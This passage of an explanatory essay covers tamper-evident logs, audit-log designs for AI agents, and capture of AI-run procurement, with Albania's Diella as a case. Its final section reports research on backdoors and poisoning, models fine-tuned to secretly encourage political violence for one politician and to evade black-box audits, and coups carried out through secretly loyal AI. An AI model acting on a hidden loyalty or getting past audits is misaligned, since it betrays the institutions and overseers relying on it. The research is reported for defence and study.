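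A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the panel saved the root, 93, when the log held only the first four bids. The office sends it one more hash, 66, and the panel combines the two to get 41, the current root, so the first four bids are unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the rules for logs of any length, where the proof may need a few more hashes. The rules also require one marker in front of each record and a different one in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

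Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. At 5,000 bids a year, the procurement office would take about 210 years to receive that many.

### From newspapers to website certificates

*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed two schemes to make it infeasible to back-date a file, even with the time-stamping service's help. One linked documents in a chain. The other used each document's hash to pick several of the service's clients, who then signed the hash, so that a forger could not choose signers who would collude.

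A year later, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the chain with a tree and suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter all the copies. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta still saw a use for the chain in records such as laboratory notebooks, where the order of entries must be trustworthy as well as the dates, because a chain is the most direct way to establish that order.

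Website certificates provided the first large test. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular website, and browsers rely on it to tell a bank from an impostor. Any certification authority that a browser trusts can issue one for any site. In 2011, someone broke into one of these authorities, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the break-in led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle-tree logs in which website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

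Google found one in September 2015. Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued a pre-certificate (the version an authority submits to the logs in advance) for google.com. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that it came from Symantec's internal testing, was valid for one day, and had probably put no users at risk.

Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the website owners' knowledge. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google's staff then searched the logs for a few minutes and found several more. Symantec audited itself again and found 164 more, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Its first report had covered less than 1% of the total. At the time, Google's Chrome browser required logging only for the most strictly checked class of certificates.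 Sleevi thought that logging the rest might have exposed the problem sooner, and Google required Symantec to log all its certificates from June 2016.

In a more recent case, Cloudflare failed to spot unauthorised certificates in the public logs, although it sells monitoring of those logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve such certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that Cloudflare runs to look up website names. Fina said they were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anybody had misused them. Cloudflare's system did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and the company had left alerts off for some of its own domains because there were too many to review. It also misfiled two private reports before its staff noticed one on a public mailing list. *Incident Report* (Youfu Zhang, 2025) listed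 the certificates publicly on 3 September, when three were still valid.

Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Many browsers reject a certificate that comes without proof that it is in the logs, but most programs that use Cloudflare's lookup service do not, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs. The procurement office could copy the browsers' rule by having its bank refuse any payment without an inclusion proof for the award.

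### Four designs for AI agents

Four papers from 2026 adapt tamper-evident logs to AI systems. They differ most in how much a reader must trust the people who run the log.

AuditWeave, a small software library (Nakrani, 2026), requires the most trust. It records six kinds of event in one hash chain: a source document, a retrieval, a data transformation, a model's output, a decision, and a human's sign-off. Each event links to the events it relied on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the evidence. Recording an event takes about 22 microseconds (millionths of a second), compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding it to a plain list, and a computer can verify 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds.

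Nakrani also made 2,000 random alterations to test logs, and the software caught all of them. But the trials only imitated a forger who left the later hashes unchanged. Nakrani acknowledges that a person who controls the storage can recompute the whole chain, and leaves publishing its last hash elsewhere to future work. So AuditWeave alone would not stop the manager in the procurement office. It also relies on the system having recorded each event accurately.

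*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, that checks each request against a written policy and gives the requester a signed receipt. The receipt ties together the request, the record of the decision and the record's place in the sequence. The record identifies the exact version of the policy. A bidder who keeps the receipt can later challenge the office to produce the matching record. The log stores hashes and a few details instead of the full request.

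The receipt also shows whether the record has been written to disk. Operating systems often hold new data in memory first, so a power cut can erase a record after the software has reported success. Waiting for the disk raised RuntimeGuard-AI's median request time from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut the number of requests it handled from about 27,000 a second to about 240. These results come from one computer running four workers at once. The slowdown would matter to a busy online service, but the procurement office would wait only about 80 seconds a year in total to record 5,000 bids.

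An earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI claimed performance that the released software did not reproduce, and Beshane rebuilt the system with narrower claims. The rebuilt system assumes that the computer, its software and the signing keys are sound. Its claims don't cover an administrator who replaces the code, keys, log and checking software together, an administrator who restores an older valid copy of the log, or requests that bypass the policy check. The system's receipt also doesn't prove that the model ran.

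Agent Flight Recorder publishes its roots where the operator cannot take them back. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, record eight things about each action:

- what the model proposed to do
- which rules the software checked, and with what result
- who approved the action
- what command actually ran
- what changed as a result
- which documents and other material the agent had read
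- which versions of the software were running
- which other agent, if any, had asked for the action

They leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between models and may contain private or proprietary material.

The recorder chains the events, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them, and places a root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each layer by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table shows the share of attempts the software detected.

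| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With roots on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not reveal edits to the last event or its deletion, because no later event contained its hash. The second version went unnoticed until there was a public root to compare it with.

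The full system takes about 48 microseconds per event, the figure given in the abstract, of which ordinary logging accounts for about 20, so the added time is nearer 27. Each event takes up 512 bytes instead of 272. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one, at assumed fees. The procurement office would take about a week to collect 100 bids, so it would do better to publish a root every day. At the cheaper rate, this would cost less than a dollar a year.

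The detailed records also make an incident easier to investigate. In a simulated attack, a text search of ordinary logs for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. Searching the detailed records by field returned only the relevant one. The comparison somewhat favors the recorder, since Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the incident and the questions. Their guarantee covers only events that reach the recorder and are written before an attacker takes over the machine.

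*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) requires the least trust in any one party, but it is only a proposed design. It assumes that the suspects produce the record, since agents and part of the logging system may work together to mislead an investigator. It places independent recording programs at five points that an agent must pass to act: calling a model, using a tool, messaging another agent, writing to memory, and delegating work. These programs number every entry, so a missing number reveals a deletion, and they continuously publish roots to a public log.

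Sardianos and colleagues also limit what investigators may conclude. With a sealed log from only one recording program, investigators may only describe what it recorded. To say what caused the harm, they must also replay the events with some of them removed. To name a responsible person or company, they need matching evidence from recorders controlled by separate organisations. The operator must publish in advance which channels it records and which it knows it doesn't, so that a court can tell whether missing evidence never existed or has disappeared. Nobody has measured HANSARD's overhead, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether a busy system could handle it. Its recorders cannot detect anything that happens outside the five points.

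### What outside witnesses can and cannot settle

A witness here is anyone outside the institution who keeps copies of its signed roots, such as a newspaper, another log operator or a losing bidder. Witnesses can tell whether today's log extends yesterday's, but not whether yesterday's log was complete or true.

They therefore work well against an administrator who replaces the keys, the code and the log together. He can rebuild the tree, sign the new root with a new key, and install a checking program that accepts it, and the office's own records will all be consistent. But he cannot change the 41 that firm A wrote down last month. Auditors have to bring their own copy of the public key and their own checking software, because he may have replaced the office's copies.

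Witnesses can't detect changes to new entries in the gap between one published root and the next. If the office publishes a root every evening, the manager has until then to rewrite that day's bids, about 20 of them. The office can close most of this gap by publishing the root of the scores before it announces an award. After a takeover, the administrator can also log false entries as events happen, and the witnesses will keep the roots of those too. Or he can stop publishing, so somebody has to notice when a root is late.

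An office could also keep two logs, and show the appeal panel one with a root of 65 and firm A one with a root of 41. Each log is internally consistent, so every proof works. Laurie and colleagues accept that a log can mislead its readers in this way, so their standard treats each log as a trusted third party. Readers can detect the deception by comparing roots, or by looking them up in one public place. The procurement office could print the latest root on every award letter. It rejects 4,000 bids a year, so many losing bidders could compare roots, and most would have a motive to do so.

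Unlogged events are harder to deal with, because a root over an incomplete log is still valid. Receipts help when the missing event is a bid, since the bidder knows that it submitted one. Numbered entries help when somebody removes a record after it has been numbered. A rule that nothing takes effect without a log entry helps most, if a separate body such as the bank enforces it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway to an agent's tools in protected hardware that can prove which program it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built it. None of these measures would detect a phone call in which the manager tells firm B what its rivals have bid.

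Witnesses don't help against false data that the institution faithfully logs. If the US Social Security Administration had chained and published every entry in its death file, the file would still have included the 6,231 living people, and the chain would have shown only that nobody had altered the entries since. Correcting such errors takes evidence from outside the log, such as a death certificate or the person turning up alive. A log can still make lying riskier, because the liar has to commit to a story before knowing what evidence will come up. It also preserves who made the entry and on what grounds, if the institution records those things.

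Personal data creates the opposite problem, because the institution may have to delete it. Removing a name from a record changes the record's hash, so an honest deletion looks like tampering. The usual solution is to keep only the hash in the log and store the content separately, encrypted. The institution can then destroy the content or its key without changing the tree. Sardianos and colleagues propose keeping the hashes for years and the content for a shorter time.

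Beshane warns that a hash does not conceal data with few possible values. Anyone who knows a claimant's name can hash it with every possible date of birth, about 36,500 of them over a century, and look for a match. The institution should therefore mix a secret random number into each record before hashing it, and destroy that number along with the content. This precaution matters more when outside witnesses are used, because nobody can withdraw a hash once it has appeared in a newspaper or on a blockchain.

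In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting the key to a single event does not make its content permanently unreadable, because the operator can derive the key again from the key for the whole batch. The operator has to destroy or replace the batch key, which the design derives from a master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law. They think that depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining details reveal. Erasure can also harm the people it protects, because a claimant can no longer use the log to show what the office knew when it refused the claim. The office should therefore not erase a file while an appeal is still possible.

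## Who can capture an AI-run institution, and through what?

A tamper-evident log records an AI-run institution's decisions accurately even if an interested party wrote the rules behind them. To capture the institution, that party has to control some part of the software or what surrounds it, so the people worth bribing or threatening are those who buy, configure, supply and maintain the system.

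### Why capture pays

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler's classic account of capture, treats regulation as something that industries buy. A government can pay subsidies, keep out competitors and fix prices, and an industry that wants these favours can offer votes and money in return. The industry usually offers more than the public does because its firms are few and each has a lot at stake. Suppose the fictional procurement office spends €50 million a year on its 1,000 contracts, and its suppliers manage to keep €5 million of that as extra profit. In a city of a million people, each resident loses €5, which is too little to justify even an hour spent finding out what happened.

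Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many trucks and so had a strong reason to oppose the railways.

This explains who wants to capture an agency. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole argued that politicians can't simply order the agency to serve the public because it has information that they lack. In their model, an agency sometimes discovers that a firm has low costs. If it reports this, the government pays the firm less. If it hides the evidence, the firm keeps the difference and can share it with the agency. The firm has a reason to share the money only when the agency has evidence to hide.

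A bribe has to be disguised, so each euro that reaches the official costs the firm 1 + λ euros, where λ is the cost of disguising that euro. If the firm's extra profit is R, the official can receive at most R/(1 + λ), and a reward of that size for honest reports makes the bribe pointless. Suppose an official discovers that a supplier can do a €50,000 job for €45,000. Then R is €5,000. If disguising the bribe doubles its cost, λ is 1, and a reward of €2,500 is enough. The government can also reduce R by paying the firm closer to its actual costs, though the firm then has less reason to cut them.

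### When the decision-maker is software

Suppliers can bribe someone who controls the software, even though the software itself has no bank account, career or family through which to influence it. The stakes Stigler described stay the same. Since one model scores every contract, an operator who can change the scoring can sell a cartel of suppliers something worth €5 million a year to them. If disguising the bribe again doubles its cost, the operator could receive up to €2.5 million, and no public office will pay its staff that much to stay honest. The office has to make the operator's position less valuable instead, for example by requiring a second person to approve every change.

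Corrupt deals also become easier to enforce. A supplier can't sue an official who takes a bribe and does nothing, but if it pays for a change to the scoring, it can submit a bid and see whether its score has gone up.

Automation can make it harder for an operator to hide information if outsiders can read the office's stored prompts and scores. However, the developer usually knows far more about the model than the office does, which may give the developer a new secret to sell.

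### Seven points of control

The table lists the places where a captor could take control of the procurement office. In a small office, one person may hold several of them.

| Point of control | Who usually holds it | What a captor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Purchasing officials and the supplier | Years of payments, and terms that keep out rivals and inspectors |
| Written rules and weights | Policy officials or a board | Criteria that favour one firm |
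| System prompt | The operator's technical staff | A change to every later decision |
| Data supplied | Bidders, other agencies, data companies | A wrong result from a correct calculation |
| Model updates | The developer | New behaviour that the office did not request |
| Administrator accounts | IT staff and contractors | Access to the prompt, data and log at once |
| Appeals | Whoever appoints the panel and sets its procedure | Wrong decisions that nobody corrects |

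The purchase contract comes first and affects most of the others. If it lets only the supplier host the model and export the data, the office becomes dependent on that supplier. If changing supplier would cost €2 million, the present one can overcharge by almost that much before the office would save money by leaving.

A captor who can change the written rules often gains more by adding an eligibility requirement than by changing the scoring weights. Even with favourable weights, the captor's firm has to submit a decent bid, but a requirement that every bidder hold a particular certificate can remove its rivals before scoring starts. The model will apply the requirement correctly, so testing the model would reveal nothing wrong.

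Control over data can have the same effect without any change to the rules, as when American officials entered living immigrants in the Death Master File.

A developer may replace the model behind the office's software without asking the office, and bids' scores can shift even if nobody intends it. The office can test an update by running last year's 5,000 bids through both the old and new versions. If 40 contracts would have gone to a different firm, and 30 of those 40 to the same firm, somebody should ask why. This test might miss a model that its developer has secretly trained to favour one party.

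An administrator who can rewrite the log can often edit the prompt and the data too, and may work for a contractor whose staff the office has never vetted. Appeals come last in the process, and controlling them makes all the earlier manipulation safer for the captor. A captor can put friends on the appeals panel, shorten the deadline for complaints, or intimidate complainants.

### A night-time change to Grok

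The system prompt takes the least effort to change. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said in a public statement that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed xAI's existing review process for such changes. xAI did not name the person in its statement.

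xAI then published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone could read them and comment. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

Users noticed the change quickly because the answers were so strange. If someone added a sentence to the procurement office's prompt that gave a little extra credit for local experience, the answers would look normal and local firms would win slightly more often. Publishing the prompt could expose such a change, but only if the published text is the one in use, and a reader of the web page can't check that. A review process also doesn't restrain the person who appoints the reviewers.

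### Albania's AI minister

In January 2025 Albania launched Diella, a chatbot that helps people use e-Albania, the state's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it the title of minister. He said the AI would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free", according to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025). The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). Diella has no staff or budget of its own.

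Diella has less legal standing than its title suggests. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) describes two presidential decrees, of 12 and 15 September 2025, that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, written two weeks after the announcement, dates the decree to 19 September and notes that Diella was not really part of the government.

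Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court dismissed their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). The majority described Diella as a platform without legal personality that helps process data. They held that using a technological tool cannot create, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official legally assigned a decision remains responsible for it. The court also expects institutions to be able to suspend an AI system if someone may have manipulated its data, Radio Nacional reports.

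The court did not decide the merits of the complaint. Two judges dissented because they thought a minister must be a real person who answers politically and legally for decisions. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the majority's view that, because Diella is only a program, the rules on who may become a minister and which other roles a minister may not hold do not apply to it. Anyone checking for conflicts of interest therefore has to examine the people who run Diella.

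Albanian procurement is not yet AI-run. El País reported in September 2026 that Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, had told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were only just complete. In November, Rama presented a new model of central purchasing and said officials were ready to start building the electronic system. According to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, Diella will assemble each bidder's file from more than 40 public registers. It will also oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but people will still make the decisions. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives autumn 2027 as the economy minister's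 target for bringing AI into procurement.

Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for particular procurement processes. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually. These plans give the software much less power than Rama promised in 2025, but it is still unclear how much an official will be able to change once Diella has checked the specifications, the ceiling and the bids.

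### The prosecution of AKSHI's leaders

Three months after Diella became a minister, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, SPAK, took action against the leaders of AKSHI, the agency that had built Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported measures against eight people. AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest on suspicion of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders. SPAK accuses two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj (Beqiri in some reports), of leading the group. The other four are three businessmen and Erion Ismaili, a deputy director of the Tirana police. No court has convicted any of the eight.

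The investigation covers 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). BIRN studied the court's decision and the companies' accounts, and Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025) reports its findings. Beqiraj's company, Soft & Solution, made almost €11 million in profit on nearly €18 million of revenue in 2024. Before 2021, when he bought it, its profits had never exceeded 28% of revenue. Agasi's company reported profits of 95.7% of revenue in its first four months. Prosecutors suspect that it existed only on paper, to pass money from Soft & Solution to Agasi.

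Prosecutors believe that officials used security rules to choose winners in advance. The officials required bidders to hold a security clearance, which few companies had, even for work that involved nothing classified. A company that SPAK links to Beqiraj won one such tender, for the Civil Aviation Authority. Neither the company nor its shareholder faces charges.

BIRN also describes a weakness in how officials set price ceilings. They ask several companies what the work should cost and use the average as the ceiling, and the same companies then bid. If three firms quote €180,000, €200,000 and €220,000 for work worth €100,000, the ceiling is €200,000. Replacing the official with software would not help if the software averaged the same three quotes.

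One competitor, Gerond Meçe, bid low and repeatedly appealed against AKSHI's criteria and results. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which covers an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that more than a dozen tenders were under appeal. According to BIRN, men posing as officers of the National Bureau of Investigation abducted Meçe on 12 August 2025, drove him to the old road from Tirana to Elbasan, and threatened him until he agreed to withdraw. SPAK says the intimidation let preselected companies keep contracts they might otherwise have lost.

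Both alleged leaders avoided arrest for months. French police arrested Beqiraj on 24 July 2026, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near the Penly nuclear power plant, and Albanian police arrested Agasi in Durrës on 26 August. A special court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, though an appeals court later overturned part of what SPAK had requested. *VIDEO/ Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* lists villas, land, bank accounts and a yacht named Skyfall among the seized property, and says that Karçanaj has to report to the prosecutors. She was still under investigation when she appeared at SPAK on 6 October, according to *Skandali tek AKSHI/ Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026). IntelliNews reported in August that prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two technology company owners but had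 not yet indicted them.

IntelliNews reports that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País found no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. The alleged scheme worked through eligibility rules, price estimates and appeals, and needed no access to a model. Rama's plan does put the software at some of the stages that were allegedly exploited. A system that reviews specifications could flag a security clearance requirement where nothing is secret, and one that reviews price ceilings could compare the quotes with prices abroad.

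This would work only if nobody with an interest in the contracts controlled the system's instructions and data. Madhyamam's *Albania’s ‘AI-generated minister’ sparks debate over accountability and corruption* reports a warning by the political scientist Lutfi Dervishi that, with manipulated data, Diella would "legitimise old corruption with new software". Better software would not have protected Meçe either. Requiring the appeals body to finish examining a complaint even if the complainant withdraws it would have been simpler and might have helped, because his rivals would then have gained much less by threatening him.

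### Does automation still reduce corruption?

In his November speech, Rama defended Albania's procurement record by saying that direct negotiation without a public notice had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. He also said that 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 had only one bid, against 32.3% in the European Union. These measures are a poor guide to rigging. SPAK accuses some of the businessmen of sham participation in tenders, which would keep those tenders out of the single-bid count.

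Researchers have found better evidence in countries that introduced electronic systems in some places before others. Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues studied public works in India and Indonesia in *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (2016). Online bidding makes it harder for officials or local cartels to keep rivals away, because bidders no longer have to collect documents or submit offers in person. The governments did not pay lower prices after the change, but roads in India were better, projects in Indonesia had shorter delays, and winning bidders more often came from outside the region. These improvements seem to have come from better contractors winning contracts.

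Research on payments gives more direct evidence on theft. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Bihar with a programme that pays villagers for public works. Local officials had received money in advance, based on forecasts. Under the new electronic system, they received it only for documented spending, and fewer layers of government handled it. Spending fell, while a separate household survey found no change in the work villagers did or the wages they received. There were also fewer fake households in the official database, and officials' reported personal wealth fell by 14%.

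Digital checks do not always have this effect. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, tested a fingerprint requirement for subsidised food in Jharkhand, another Indian state. By itself, the requirement did not reduce theft, but it cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an ID. In Bihar, the software came with changes to who handled the money and what they had to document, which may explain much of the difference.

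None of these systems used AI to choose winners, so the studies are better evidence for electronic bidding and payment than for an AI minister. They also measure theft by many local officials, whereas capturing a central system takes only a few people. Suppose online bidding saves the procurement office €500 in small bribes on each contract, or €500,000 a year, but capture of the central system would cost it €5 million a year. Automation then reduces the expected cost of corruption only if the chance that somebody has captured the system in a given year is below 10%. Small bribes show up in surveys and accounts, but nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of capture, because a successful captor makes the office appear free of corruption.

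## Can a model be trained to serve someone in secret?

A model can be trained to serve someone in secret, although researchers have so far shown this only for narrow purposes and in models well behind the leading ones. Someone who trains a secret preference into a model can capture an institution without changing its written rules, its system prompt or its data. In the fictional procurement office, the appeal panel could read the whole log and the prompt in force and find nothing wrong, because the preference would be in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

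### From bias to loyalty

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes three ways to train a model to advance an attacker's interests: systematic bias, a backdoor and a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) distinguishes narrow loyalties from general ones.

Systematic bias shows up in most of a model's answers on a subject, as when a model gives local firms three extra marks on every bid. Banerjee and Aarne worry about it least, because an evaluator who asks enough questions on the subject will notice. Removing the bias is harder, because developers can't easily trace it to particular training documents and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

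A backdoor is a trained response to a fixed trigger, such as a phrase. The procurement model could score bids accurately until one contains a certain odd sentence, and then give that bid full marks. Testers who don't know the sentence will almost never type it. An attacker can also require two cues at once, so that a test that includes only one doesn't trigger the backdoor.

A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to advance one party's interests covertly while otherwise behaving normally. Researchers call that party the principal. A model with a narrow loyalty acts for its principal only in one kind of situation, which it recognises by its meaning, without needing a password. For example, if firm B were the principal, the model could raise B's quality score whenever B was within three points of the leader. A model with a general loyalty would look for ways to help B in any task, perhaps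 by wording a specification to suit B or discouraging a rival's appeal. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence and awareness to scheme for a principal in this way, but might gain them in the near future.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar treat secret loyalty as a route to seizing power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to overthrow a government has so far needed many helpers, such as soldiers and civil servants, and any of them may refuse or talk. AI systems that could do the same work and obeyed the plotters would remove this obstacle. Openly building an army or a ministry that obeys one person would provoke resistance. A model with a secret loyalty could pass the government's tests, spread through its agencies as they bought it, and act on that loyalty only when the plotters were ready. Models also help to build later models,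 so a secretly loyal one might pass its loyalty on. The argument depends on models far more capable than a bid scorer needs to be, and on nobody finding the loyalty first.

### Who could install one

Developers train a model in two main stages, which are open to different attackers. In pre-training, the model learns from a large body of text, much of it from the public web, so an outsider can tamper with the training data by publishing text online. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on it. Users could then get past the model's safety rules. But an outsider can't control whether the text will survive the developer's filters or what the model will learn from it. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether anyone could install a sophisticated loyalty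 this way.

In post-training, the developer uses example conversations and ratings of the model's answers to turn it into an assistant. Most of this material is private, so the attacker usually has to be an employee or a contractor. An insider can study the filters and write examples that get past them, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this material less strictly than web text. Outsiders may also be able to influence the model if the developer trains on users' feedback, since a coordinated group could prompt it to give biased answers and rate each one "thumbs up". After training, someone with server access could replace the weights with a doctored version.

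Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and company insiders moderately likely ones. Among insiders, they single out executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. They also list terrorist groups and AI agents that tamper with the training of their successors. They leave out criminals who want money, because data theft and ransomware pay better for less effort.

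That is plausible for attacks on the leading developers, but the suppliers' cartel that would gain €5 million a year from the procurement office has an easier target. If the office hires a contractor to adapt a freely available model to its bids, the cartel only has to bribe the contractor.

### What 250 documents can do

Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as the collections grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger, then several hundred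 random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until it met the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

The attack did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model.

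The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

Producing gibberish is much simpler than serving somebody's interests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the post-training that a real product goes through. In a related experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones.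 According to the paper, the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could train a frontier model to steal data.

Banerjee and Aarne use the result to estimate how good a filter would have to be. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to publish 250,000 of them for 250 to get through. Those 250,000 would make up only about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion training tokens they assume for a very large model. But nobody has shown that 250 would be enough for a model of that size, and 250,000 similar documents would give the developer many more chances to notice the attack.

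### A model loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger trained something closer to loyalty into three open Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to serve an unnamed politician. The models were meant to encourage a user to commit political violence or sabotage only if the user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician. In every other conversation, they were meant to behave as ordinary assistants.

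The training file contained about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the user was extreme on behalf of the politician, and the assistant encouraged them. In others, the user supported the politician without being extreme, or was extreme on behalf of someone else, and the assistant refused.

Lamerton and Roger then tested each model on 200 new conversations that met the conditions, and each showed the loyalty in about 70% of them. The models behaved normally in 97.5% to 98.5% of conversations where the user was not extreme in the way the conditions required, and in 99% to 100% of conversations about another politician. The refusals in the training file made the models this selective. Without them, a 7-billion-parameter model behaved normally in only 78% and 81% of these two kinds of conversation, and it acted most often for politicians who resembled the one it was trained to serve.

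The loyalty was much harder to install than a backdoor. Using the same method, Lamerton and Roger installed a backdoor that made a model answer "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" with a declaration of love for the politician. The backdoor took fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty took the whole file, about 67 times as many. This is another reason to doubt that 250 documents could install such a loyalty.

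They audited the loyal models with black-box access, which means being able to query a model without seeing its weights, training data or code. They used five techniques:

- asking the model outright whom it serves
- writing the start of its answer, such as the beginning of a confession, and letting it continue
- doing the same in a scratchpad that the model might treat as private
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text about its loyalty
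- opening a conversation and letting the model write both sides

They repeated these at five levels of knowledge, with 30 attempts per technique. The table shows how often each model revealed its loyalty across all five techniques combined. Lamerton and Roger checked by hand every case that an AI judge had flagged.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
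| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Zero successes in 150 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%, so a very persistent auditor might eventually succeed. Knowing the name helped, but the best result for any one technique was still only 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model outright.

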